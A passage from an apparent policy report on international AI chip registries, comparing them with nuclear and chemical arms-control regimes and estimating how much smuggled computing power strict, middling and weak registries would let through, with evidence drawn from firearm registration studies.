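*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes such a system for North Korea. American negotiators wanted a full declaration of its nuclear sites, which North Korea could see as a target list for a preventive attack. North Korea would instead hash each site's entry into a code, then hash the codes together in pairs, repeating until one code remained. It would hand over only that code. To open one entry later, it would show the entry and one neighbouring code from each level, and the Americans would recompute the final code and check that it matched the one they held.

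The same method would work for chips. Twenty million entries would need 25 levels, because 2^25 is about 34 million. The proof for one chip would be 25 codes of 32 bytes each, 800 bytes in total, and would reveal nothing about the other chips.

The North Korean design also helps inspectors with undeclared sites. It divides the country into 151,200 points, each with an entry even if nothing is there. If the Americans suspected a place, they would name its coordinates and North Korea would have to open that entry. If the entry showed a declared site, the Americans could wait for a routine visit, but an empty entry would call for a special inspection. A chip registry could use serial numbers instead of coordinates. An inspector who found an H100 in a warehouse would ask the state to open the entry for its serial number, and the state could not add a missing entry at that point.

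*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea to objects that move. Each warhead has a "passport" made of sealed entries. Every new entry includes the previous entry's code, so nobody can rewrite an earlier entry without breaking the chain. With each update, the state supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a state could prove that it had not moved a warhead to a forbidden place without saying where the warhead was.

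The seal is only as secure as its hash function. If a state could find two records with the same code, it could seal both and later open whichever suited it. Researchers have found such matches for an older function, SHA-1. Perry and Philippe and colleagues therefore propose combining several functions, so that the seal holds as long as one of them does. This would also let the United States and Russia each contribute a function they trust.

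Sealing a registry's data would make some of the registry's other work harder. For example, officials could not spot duplicate serial numbers if they could not read them. States might therefore leave serial numbers readable and seal only the owner and the address, although other states could then count each state's chips.

Random sampling would also gradually reveal the addresses to inspectors. In the earlier example, one round of 2,990 checks would take them to about 950 of 1,000 sites. Asking owners to send in the chosen chips would keep the addresses sealed, but would not prove that the chips had been at those addresses. Sealing therefore protects the list better from other governments and outside thieves than from the inspectorate.

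A commitment also cannot show that a record was true when the state sealed it. If a state sealed entries for only 100,000 of its 110,000 chips, every entry would open correctly and every proof would pass. Perry acknowledges that any such system relies on accurate data, but argues that the American and Russian warhead databases are probably accurate because a government that kept a false set could lose track of its own weapons. This argument is less reassuring for chips, because a covert program could keep its own list of 10,000 accelerators, and losing a few of them would cost money but would not be catastrophic.

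## Supplier groups and universal declarations in arms control

Governments have used export controls and universal declarations for decades to limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and missile technology. Exporting countries coordinate their controls through supplier groups. Most countries have also joined treaties that require them to declare what they hold and admit inspectors, much as a chip registry would.

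### What each arrangement requires

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters responded by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The Australia Group began after Iraq attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons made partly from imported ingredients. Seven Western governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) two years after the Australia Group began.

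| Arrangement | Began | Members | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 48 governments | License listed goods, and sell nuclear equipment only to states that accept inspection of all their nuclear material, with a few exceptions |
| Australia Group | 1985 | 42 countries and the EU | License listed chemicals, pathogens and the equipment for handling them |
| MTCR | 1987 | 35 governments | Presume denial for missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres; decide on lesser items case by case |
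| IAEA safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 | About 190 states | Members without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material and admit inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 193 states | Declare and destroy chemical weapons, declare industrial use of listed chemicals, and admit inspectors |

The supplier groups are arrangements between governments, not treaties. Members agree on the lists by consensus, write them into their own laws and decide on each licence themselves. They also tell each other about sales they have refused, so that a buyer cannot simply buy from another country. None of the groups has inspectors, and none can bind a government that stays out.

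The declaration systems bind nearly every state but rely on each state to report what it has. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a firm that did research for Urenco, a European company that enriched uranium (raised its share of uranium-235). Urenco used gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to separate uranium-235 from the heavier isotope. Khan went home with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies.

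In the late 1980s he began selling the technology to other governments. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* names Iran and North Korea as his main customers for most of the following years. Libya then ordered 10,000 centrifuges, far more than his partners could have bought from European firms without attracting attention.

The network had a Malaysian engineering company machine thousands of components and ship them to Dubai. The company later said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in Turkey supplied motors and electronics, and a South African firm built piping. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had weak export laws. Turkey and South Africa were members, so membership did not guarantee that a government knew what workshops in its country were making.

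In October 2003 American and British officials arranged for a ship taking centrifuge parts to Libya to stop in Italy, where officials unloaded the parts. Libya gave up its weapons program that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. He had kept selling long after intelligence agencies began watching him. According to the Los Angeles Times, he sold Libya plans for a bomb at least 18 months after American and British agencies had concluded that he was running a smuggling ring and that Libya was probably a customer.

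Declarations did no better than the supplier group. Libya and Iran both belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had safeguards agreements, but they did not have to declare centrifuge parts on arrival because the parts contained no nuclear material. In April 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every member state to adopt export controls on goods for weapons of mass destruction. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export control law in 2010, seven years after the shipment to Libya.

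### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and declared the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year and found all the fuel in place, most recently in November 1990.

Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium by several methods. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, engineers were installing electromagnetic separators, which use large magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. The United States had used this method for its first bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient. The suppliers' lists barely covered the equipment. For its centrifuge program, Iraq bought designs and parts from German engineers and companies. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, from exportcontrols.info, uses that program to illustrate how carefully some governments plan their foreign purchases.

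Some of the undeclared work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection but had no information to justify one. Exporting governments had records of some of Iraq's purchases but did not routinely send them to the agency.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash plan to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel. Inspectors came only every six months or so, so Iraq might have removed the fuel just after one visit and processed much of it before the next. American bombing in January 1991 stopped the plan.

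The Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers in Iraq after the Gulf War. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying separator magnets away from a site it was trying to inspect, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to an enrichment program the next month. It revealed more, including a crash plan to build a bomb, only after the official who had run its weapons programs defected in 1995. The enrichment program had involved thousands of people but had produced far too little enriched uranium for a bomb.

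All the material Iraq had declared was present, so inspecting it more often would have protected the reactor fuel but would not have led anyone to the undeclared site at Tarmiya.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

The IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), it aims to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. A state that adopts it must report much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, enrichment research, the use of every building at a nuclear site, and factories that make sensitive equipment such as centrifuge rotors. It must also report its exports of such equipment every quarter.

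Inspectors can visit more places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already at the site, and swab for traces of uranium or plutonium. If Iraq had been under these rules, inspectors could have asked to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha, and a false declaration about Tarmiya would have been a violation before any uranium arrived there.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary, though. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024. Another 47 had only the older safeguards agreement, and four had neither.

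Adopting the protocol does not immediately settle whether a state is hiding anything. In a 2026 statement to the IAEA's board, the European Union noted that the agency had reached its "broader conclusion" for 75 states, meaning that all their nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency was still evaluating 63 other states that had both agreements.

States with little nuclear material pose a different problem because they can sign a protocol that suspends most reporting and inspection. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the protocol's original version was a weakness, since inspectors could not check whether a state still qualified. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about the 15 states that still had that version at the end of 2024. Several registry proposals include an exemption for small chip owners, which could create the same problem unless inspectors kept the right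 to check whether owners qualified.

A determined state can also refuse access or delay it for years. The IAEA assessed in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that three Iranian sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. More than twenty years later, Iran had still not credibly explained the undeclared material and activities there.

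Inspectors can lose track of even declared material, as they did in Iran after the attacks of 2025. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent before the attacks (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). That is roughly ten significant quantities.

The protocol is also weak at detecting small plants that use domestically made equipment. If a state makes its own centrifuges in an undeclared workshop, there may be no foreign sale to report and no known building to visit. Inspectors would then depend on a tip or on traces that escaped from the site.

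### How the two systems came to depend on each other

After Iraq, governments linked supplier controls to inspections. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. It also made comprehensive IAEA safeguards a condition for selling nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons, so these states have to accept the declaration system before the group's members will sell to them. Since 2011 the group's guidelines have generally also required an Additional Protocol for sales of enrichment technology.

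Supplier controls also help the IAEA check what states declare. The equipment that states must report under the Additional Protocol comes from the suppliers' list, so the agency can compare what one country says it exported with what another says it has. After the Khan affair, the agency set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade, and some companies now tell it about suspicious enquiries. A refused order does not appear in export records, but it can be the earliest sign that a government wants something it has not declared.

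Iran's uranium imports show why these reports have to come from every supplier. In February 2003, after enquiries from the IAEA, Iran acknowledged that it had imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium in 1991 without declaring it. The seller was China, which was then outside both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A prompt report from China could have exposed the omission almost twelve years earlier.

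Inspections have also exposed suppliers. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuge equipment. Iran said the contamination came with imported parts, and in 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA some of its own components for comparison. The results largely supported Iran's account and so confirmed a trade that export controls had failed to stop.

The condition of supply works only if suppliers insist on it. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that a proposed American nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia would permit inspections at two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Such a rule would not have covered Iraq's enrichment plants, which were undeclared.

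### Evidence on supply controls

Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) makes the strongest case that supply controls no longer work against centrifuges. Kemp, a former State Department adviser, examined formerly secret American and British government studies and the history of centrifuge development in about twenty countries. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

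Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with few technical staff and modest resources. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. Kemp concluded that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials, because the technology had not advanced since the 1960s while their industries had improved.

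Kemp's evidence is good on whether countries could build centrifuges but weaker on how long controls delayed them. A history of programs leaves out countries that never started one, perhaps because it looked too hard. Kemp found that Libya, and possibly Iraq, had been limited by their own institutions, and he accepted that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. Libya had bought designs and parts from Khan but still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its program.

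Studying the legal market led Eliza Gheorghe to a more favourable view of controls. Her *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) argues that nuclear weapons spread when suppliers compete, because buyers can play them off against each other, and that the great powers can prevent this if they cooperate. She compared three periods and examined India, South Korea and Romania in detail.

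| Period | States that acquired nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | 1, while South Africa gave its weapons up |

The numbers fit her theory, but they cover only ten states, and much else changed in the same years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and many states relied on American protection. Her account of how states got the technology is harder to dismiss. By her count, legal nuclear trade helped eight of the ten weapons programs to some degree. Kemp may be right that a state could build weapons without imports, but most of the states that built them preferred to import.

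Imports mainly save time, so export controls should delay a program. The history of two programs that Khan helped is consistent with this. Pakistan was enriching small amounts of uranium by 1978, little more than two years after Khan returned home, while European companies were still supplying it. Iran obtained designs and parts from Khan's network in 1987 but did not begin testing centrifuges with uranium gas until 1999. Iran was also recovering from a war and had fewer experienced staff, so the controls cannot explain the whole difference.

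Lisa Koch argued in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that the secondary effects of supply controls slowed weapons programs. CISSM (2023), a security studies center at the University of Maryland, similarly judged that denying technology had slowed determined states but rarely stopped them. It found cooperative arrangements weaker than some governments wanted, but more stable.

Some of the effect may be invisible because deterred states never start a weapons program. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred states that depend on the United States. Washington therefore imposed sanctions mainly on isolated governments, which seldom changed course. Counting only those sanctions would make the policy seem to have failed more often than it did.

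### Evidence on the treaty

More than 190 countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has left. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. But North Korea separated plutonium while a member, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

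Statistical studies disagree about how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has limited proliferation. Political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 of them in 2016. Six found that members were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

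Because states choose whether to join a treaty, membership can look very effective even when it changes nothing. Suppose 160 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and 150 of them join, while 20 states are interested and 10 of them join. If the treaty has no effect and half of the interested states in each group start programs, 5 of the 160 members will have one, or 3 percent, compared with 5 of the 20 non-members, or 25 percent.

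Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this. They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate its willingness to accept such commitments, then compared members with similarly willing non-members. Members were still less likely to seek nuclear weapons. CSIS's essay questions whether any such correction can be enough, since a government's real interest in a bomb is secret and may affect both its decision to join and its later behavior. Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is good evidence that the treaty had some effect, but the size of that effect remains uncertain.

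### How far the comparison holds for chips

Export controls start from a much better position with AI chips than with centrifuges. Belfield reports that each of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Khan could ask a Malaysian workshop to machine centrifuge parts, but no workshop can make an H100. The drawings he sold were also useful for decades, and Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* traces Iran's second-generation centrifuges back to them. By contrast, an advanced chip design is of little use to a state without an advanced fabrication plant.

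This advantage may not last. Kemp argued that the requirements for a bomb stayed the same while countries' abilities grew. With AI, better algorithms lower the requirements too, so countries could meet them sooner. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more of them want it, and governments may eventually be unable to sustain enforcement. RAND concludes that export controls and cloud access rules delay proliferation for a limited time. Belfield also concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training across many places.

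Chip inspectors have an advantage over nuclear inspectors because chips wear out. If smugglers diverted 2,000 chips a year and each lasted five years, a hidden stock would level off at 10,000. Enriched uranium would keep accumulating, since uranium-235 takes about 700 million years to lose half its atoms. However, control lists for chips also go out of date quickly. Nvidia redesigned its products within months of the first American limits, whereas the basic centrifuge has hardly changed in half a century.

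Supplier groups are poorly suited to the pace of new chip releases. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers electronics, has 42 members and decides by consensus. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite it as one of their models, but Russia is a member and can block decisions, so the United States and its allies have made most of their recent chip controls outside it. China and Taiwan are not members. A registry that listed every accelerator design by default would need fewer agreements about thresholds than a group that debated each new chip.

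The number of lawful buyers is a greater difficulty. Only a few dozen countries have nuclear power plants, and their governments know the operators well. AI chips go to thousands of companies, and other civilian goods have been hard to control in some cases. *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards* finds that many foreign-made parts in drones used in the Ukraine war were available on the open market, and that resale was an even harder problem than the original purchase. AI accelerators are easier to control than most drone parts because few households or small factories need them.

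The Chemical Weapons Convention is the better guide because its inspectors deal with a large commercial industry. Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected 241 industrial sites a year, out of about 5,000 that it could visit. Companies accepted these inspections, which check that plants are not making forbidden chemicals but do not trace every drum after its sale. A chip registry would need a record of each chip, which is feasible only because accelerators are expensive and have serial numbers.

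Inspectors cannot detect chips by swabbing for traces, so they would also have to rely more on suppliers than the IAEA does. Every maker would need to report refused and suspended orders to the registry, as well as sales. For example, if Super Micro's compliance team had been required to tell an outside body when it put Company-1's shipments on hold, that body would have had a warning that two managers could not cancel.

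Commercial interests would make such reporting harder to enforce than it has been for nuclear goods. Gheorghe's theory depends on great powers being willing to restrain sellers, but the United States is home to the largest chip seller and agreed to take a share of the proceeds from H20 sales to China. If China began exporting Ascend chips in large numbers, each government would have to refuse customers that the other might accept.

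Demand differs even more. Kemp told MIT News that most countries with centrifuge technology had stopped short of a bomb, apparently satisfied that they could build one if they needed to. Nearly every government wants AI chips for ordinary reasons, so the promise of supply is a stronger incentive to join a registry than nuclear technology was to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the states that joined would also hold large numbers of the machines a covert program needs. A country with 100,000 declared accelerators could expel the inspectors and start a forbidden training run the same week, whereas a country without enrichment plants would need years to make its first bomb after leaving the nuclear treaty.

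## How much a registry would shrink illicit supply

Under a universal registry, a covert program could still get old chips that owners left out of the first declaration, chips that were declared and later diverted, chips that makers produced without registering, and chips that holdout states bought lawfully and passed on. Under export controls, nearly all illicit supply comes from diverted lawful sales, so researchers can estimate it from smuggling cases. Nobody has run a chip registry, so any estimate of how many chips would evade it has to start from assumptions.

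### The break-even point

The total to estimate is:

illicit supply = undeclared old stock + diverted declared stock + undeclared production + leakage through holdouts

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of a world total of roughly 20 million. A registry, which would require a treaty and inspectors, would therefore do better than export controls only if its four leaks together came to less than 3 percent of the world total.

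This break-even point is as uncertain as the smuggling estimate. Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e would put it between 1.4 and 8 percent. The estimate leaves out the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, which may have given Huawei the equivalent of 450,000 to 650,000 H100s. A registry that tracked dies would probably have exposed those orders early, so it seems fair to count them as supply that the controls failed to stop. Including them would raise the break-even point to roughly 6 percent.

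All these shares measure computing power, not the number of chips. The Institute for Progress essay *The H20 Problem* reports that three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips for over $16 billion. At the ratio Epoch AI gives for earlier H20 imports, those chips would have about as much computing power as 195,000 H100s, but registering them would take more than 1.3 million entries.

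### A strict, a middling and a weak registry

Suppose a registry starts with the 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025, and makers add another 30 million in its first year, about what recent growth implies, for a world total of 50 million. If smuggling under export controls kept pace with that growth, smugglers would by then have moved 3 percent of the total, or 1.5 million H100e. This is a reasonable guess because, by Epoch AI's medians, smugglers moved three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, while sales grew about 2.5-fold a year. The American rule of November 2026 could make this estimate too high.

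The size of each leak depends on how well the registry works:

- **Undeclared old stock.** The strict registry misses 1.5 percent of the existing chips, because Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a determined search to trace 98.5 percent. The middling one misses 5 percent, or a million H100e, which is about what Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unexplained after tracing. The weak one misses 10 percent.
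- **Diverted declared stock.** Inspectors check 6,000, 1,000 or 300 chips in a round, which gives them a 95 percent chance of noticing a loss of 0.05, 0.3 or 1 percent. Diverters take exactly that much, and nobody recovers the chips.
- **Undeclared production.** Only Huawei hides any output, since Nvidia and other TSMC customers rely on suppliers in several countries. It hides 1, 5 or 25 percent of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026.
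- **Leakage through holdouts.** Under the strict registry, ten outsiders may hold 2,000 H100s each and pass on all of them. Under the middling one, outsiders buy 1 percent of new computing power and pass on a third of it. Under the weak one they buy 5 percent and also pass on a third.

The results are illustrations, not forecasts.

| H100e after one year | Strict | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
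| Undeclared old stock | 300,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Diverted declared stock | 25,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |
| Undeclared production | 8,800 | 44,000 | 220,000 |
| Leakage through holdouts | 20,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Total | 353,800 | 1,294,000 | 3,220,000 |
| Share of 50 million | 0.7% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The strict registry would cut illicit supply by about three-quarters compared with unilateral export controls. The middling one would cut it by 14 percent, and the weak one would more than double it. If smuggling is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the middling registry would also allow more illicit supply than the controls.

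Undeclared existing chips make up most of the leaks in all three cases. If the strict registry kept all its other rules but missed 10 percent of existing chips, its leaks would rise to 4.1 percent, well above the break-even point. If the middling registry missed only 1.5 percent, its leaks would fall to 1.2 percent. The first declaration therefore matters more than everything inspectors do in the first year.

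A registry would also have to deal with the chips that smugglers have already sold. If no holder registered them, slightly more than 3 percent of the existing stock would be unregistered on the registry's first day. The strict case assumes that holders register more than half of these chips, which would probably require an amnesty.

Undeclared production is the smallest or second-smallest source of illicit supply in each case, and Huawei's low output limits it. Even if Huawei registered none of its chips, they would make up about 1.8 percent of the total. That maximum could rise after 2028 as Chinese memory production grows.

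An earlier forecast is a reason not to rely on any of these totals. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, estimated that buyers linked to China could smuggle about 5,500 advanced chips in 2025 if they tried to obtain large quantities and the US government took no new measures. Their 95 percent interval was 150 to 200,000 chips. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 280,000 chips, about fifty times their central estimate, although Epoch AI's range starts at 110,000.

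Grunewald and Aird also judged that six US measures, including a registry of controlled chips abroad and a larger budget for BIS, would together cut the chance of smugglers moving more than 25,000 chips in 2025 from 20% to 5% or less. They gave no separate figure for the registry.

### What the remaining supply could do

The benefit of cutting illicit supply from 3 percent to 0.7 percent depends on what a treaty is trying to prevent. The chips leaked under export controls would be enough for about 280 simultaneous training runs of GPT-4's size, and those leaked under the strict registry would be enough for about 67. A covert program that wanted one such run would need only 1.5 percent of the chips leaked under the strict registry, so neither system would make chips scarce for it.

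The reduction matters more if the danger is a covert program that keeps up with the leading companies. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is close to the 1.5 million that the controls would let through but almost five times what would leak past the strict registry. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The result depends on how fast algorithms improve and how many of the improvements reach the covert project.

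The weak registry's 2 million H100e of undeclared old stock could be more dangerous than the same amount spread over a black market, because a single government could hold most of it and use it at once. Smugglers now sell to many competing buyers, and a covert program would have to collect its chips from those buyers.

### Displacement

The table adds up the four leaks as if they were independent, but buyers who lose one source will look for another. Suppose the middling registry adopted the strict rule on holdouts, reducing that leak from 100,000 H100e to 20,000. If half of the buyers who lost that source found a corrupt cloud company inside the registry, illicit supply would fall by 40,000 H100e, not 80,000.

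Buyers have already moved in this way under the controls. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that chip orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese companies have subsidiaries, surged over the past year (FDD 2026). A boom in data center construction explains part of the rise. Grunewald and Aird had expected that smugglers could move to other transit countries if BIS restricted sales to one.

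Closing a route normally raises the black-market price, which drives away some buyers and attracts more sellers. Margins are wide enough that a small increase in smugglers' costs would probably have little effect. Grunewald and Aird estimated that smuggling through a front cloud company would add about 3 percent to the cost of a chip, and through shell companies about 25 percent, though their ranges were extremely wide. On a $25,000 H100, that is about $800 or $6,250. At the black market's one and a half to two times the normal price, even the costlier method leaves a profit of $6,250 to $18,750. A registry that doubled the smugglers' costs would reduce their profits but might not reduce the number of chips much.

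Some buyers would turn to Chinese chips instead, which would increase demand for undeclared production. Chinese chips have been a poor substitute so far. CNAS found that, of 22 notable models made entirely in China and whose training hardware was known, only two had been trained on Chinese chips by 2025.

### Lawful sales to China

A registry treaty might make it legal to sell advanced chips to China, since China would have little reason to accept inspections while still under an embargo. Most of today's smuggled chips seem to go to commercial buyers, who would prefer to buy legally, with a warranty and at a normal price. Grunewald and Aird guessed in 2023 that smuggling of better chips would almost stop if Chinese companies could buy enough of the A800 and H800, the slower chips that Nvidia was then allowed to sell them.

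Events since then support this only in part. When the United States lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025, gray-market demand seemed to fall, according to Epoch AI. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the black market recovered. Lohn (2026) testified in April that China had not yet bought any of the chips Washington began permitting in late 2025, and that smuggling continued. He attributed this to China's apparent policy of favoring domestic chipmakers even if it meant shortages.

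A treaty would have to commit China to allowing chip imports, because US permission to export is not enough to bring buyers into the lawful market. China might refuse in order to protect Huawei. Chinese companies that wanted Nvidia chips would then still need smugglers, though to evade a Chinese rule instead of an American one. A covert program would also keep using the black market whatever the law allowed, because it could not register its purchases.

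### Seizure of declared chips

Lawful sales would reduce the black market but increase the number of chips a government could take over if it left the treaty. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100e, including chips its companies rent abroad. Suppose open trade gave China 15 percent of the 50 million H100e in the example. China would then have 7.5 million H100e on its territory, five times what the controls were assumed to let through. Every chip would be in the registry, and inspectors would know immediately if the government expelled them, but they could not stop it from using the chips.

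The AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China agreement would let both countries build many more chips while forbidding certain research on them. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls this computing power "dry tinder", according to the project's post *additional research for plan a*. If the agreement collapsed, either government could quickly turn its chips to the forbidden research. The post suggests limiting computing power instead, which would also be easier to enforce. In the comments, a defender of the plan replies that the growth in computing power is deliberate, because better algorithms spread to covert projects but chips do not, so a large declared stock keeps those projects far behind.

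The disagreement shows a flaw in measuring success as a percentage. If the world stock grew from 50 million H100e to 125 million, the million undeclared H100e under the middling registry would fall from 2 percent of the total to 0.8 percent, even though their number had not changed. The stock that governments could seize would also be two and a half times as large, so the collapse of a treaty could have worse consequences even though the percentage had improved.

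The agreement behind a universal registry could realistically collapse. According to Astral Codex Ten, Russia and the United States maintained their START nuclear arms agreements for decades, but the last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. States could reduce the risk of collapse by capping the number of chips located in any one country, but this would bring back some of the scarcity that supports a black market.

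### States that divert their own chips

The 3 percent baseline counts chips smuggled across a border in violation of American rules. A government that already has chips could hide some without smuggling, by moving them from a state laboratory to a hidden building or ordering a company to do so. Scher and Thiergart think that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips if it already had them.

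The AI Futures Project has estimated how much computing power China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before an agreement. According to a reader's comment on *additional research for plan a*, the project estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power before the United States had unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that both governments act competently. Of the 20 million H100e in the example, that would be 20,000 to 280,000. The strict case's 300,000 is slightly above that range, which covers only China.

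The United States could hide more, because its companies own most of the world's chips. One percent of what the five hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025 would be about 143,000 H100e. American export controls don't limit this, because they apply to other countries' purchases. A registry could be useful here even without beating the 3 percent baseline, because under the controls nobody outside the United States can check its chips.

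*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more optimistic. It argues that if states located and tracked a very large percentage of chips on the agreement's first day, an evader would have few chips left to hide. It adds that a secret network of small machines would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report it. This is persuasive for a private group, but a government could put its chips in a few buildings and choose the staff.

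### Evidence from firearm laws

Nobody has measured how a chip registry affects smuggling, but researchers have studied laws that license gun buyers or register guns. In the United States these laws vary by state, so researchers can compare states with and without them.

*Relationship Between Licensing, Registration, and Other Gun Sales Laws* (Webster, Vernick and Hepburn, 2001) calculates the share of all traced crime guns from 25 cities that were first sold by dealers in the same state. Police trace a gun recovered in a crime by following it back to the dealer who first sold it.

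| Laws in the city's state | Cities | Average share first sold in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and licensing | 5 | 33.7% |
| One of the two | 7 | 72.7% |
| Neither | 13 | 84.2% |

Other differences between the cities explained little of the gap between the top and bottom groups. Webster and colleagues concluded that states with both laws seemed to do better at keeping guns sold there away from criminals. The share was also lower in cities where more people nearby lived in another state with neither law, which suggests that criminals bought guns there instead.

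The share of crime guns that came from in-state dealers doesn't measure how many guns criminals had, though. In a city without either law, about 84 of every 100 crime guns came from in-state dealers and 16 from elsewhere. If the laws cut in-state sales to criminals and nobody replaced the lost guns, an in-state share of 33.7 percent would mean that only about 24 crime guns remained, 8 of them from in-state dealers. If criminals replaced every lost gun with one from another state, there would still be 100, with 34 from in-state dealers and 66 from elsewhere. The measured shares fit both cases, and the true total probably lies between them.

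The study also compared cities at a single point in time, so it cannot prove that the laws caused the difference. Only five of the cities were in states with both laws. The study grouped states that had only registration with states that had only licensing. Cities in that group differed little from cities with neither law, which suggests that the combination mattered most. For chips, the nearest equivalent would be a registry whose operators approve each transfer, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

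*Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* reviews four later studies of laws requiring gun buyers to get a permit from a public authority. The studies compared each state with a weighted mixture of other states that had similar death rates before the law changed. Firearm homicides fell by 28 to 40 percent after a state adopted the law and rose by 47 percent after a state repealed it. The estimates come from only two states, Connecticut and Missouri, and they measure deaths rather than illegal guns. The laws also require permits for people, not records of weapons.

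*Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* widened the comparison to Michigan and Maryland. It compared states that repealed their licensing laws with nine that kept theirs, and Maryland, which adopted one, with 38 that had never had one. A universal chip registry would leave no such comparison group, so even after it began, researchers would struggle to tell how much of any fall in smuggling it had caused. It would help if some regions joined earlier than others.

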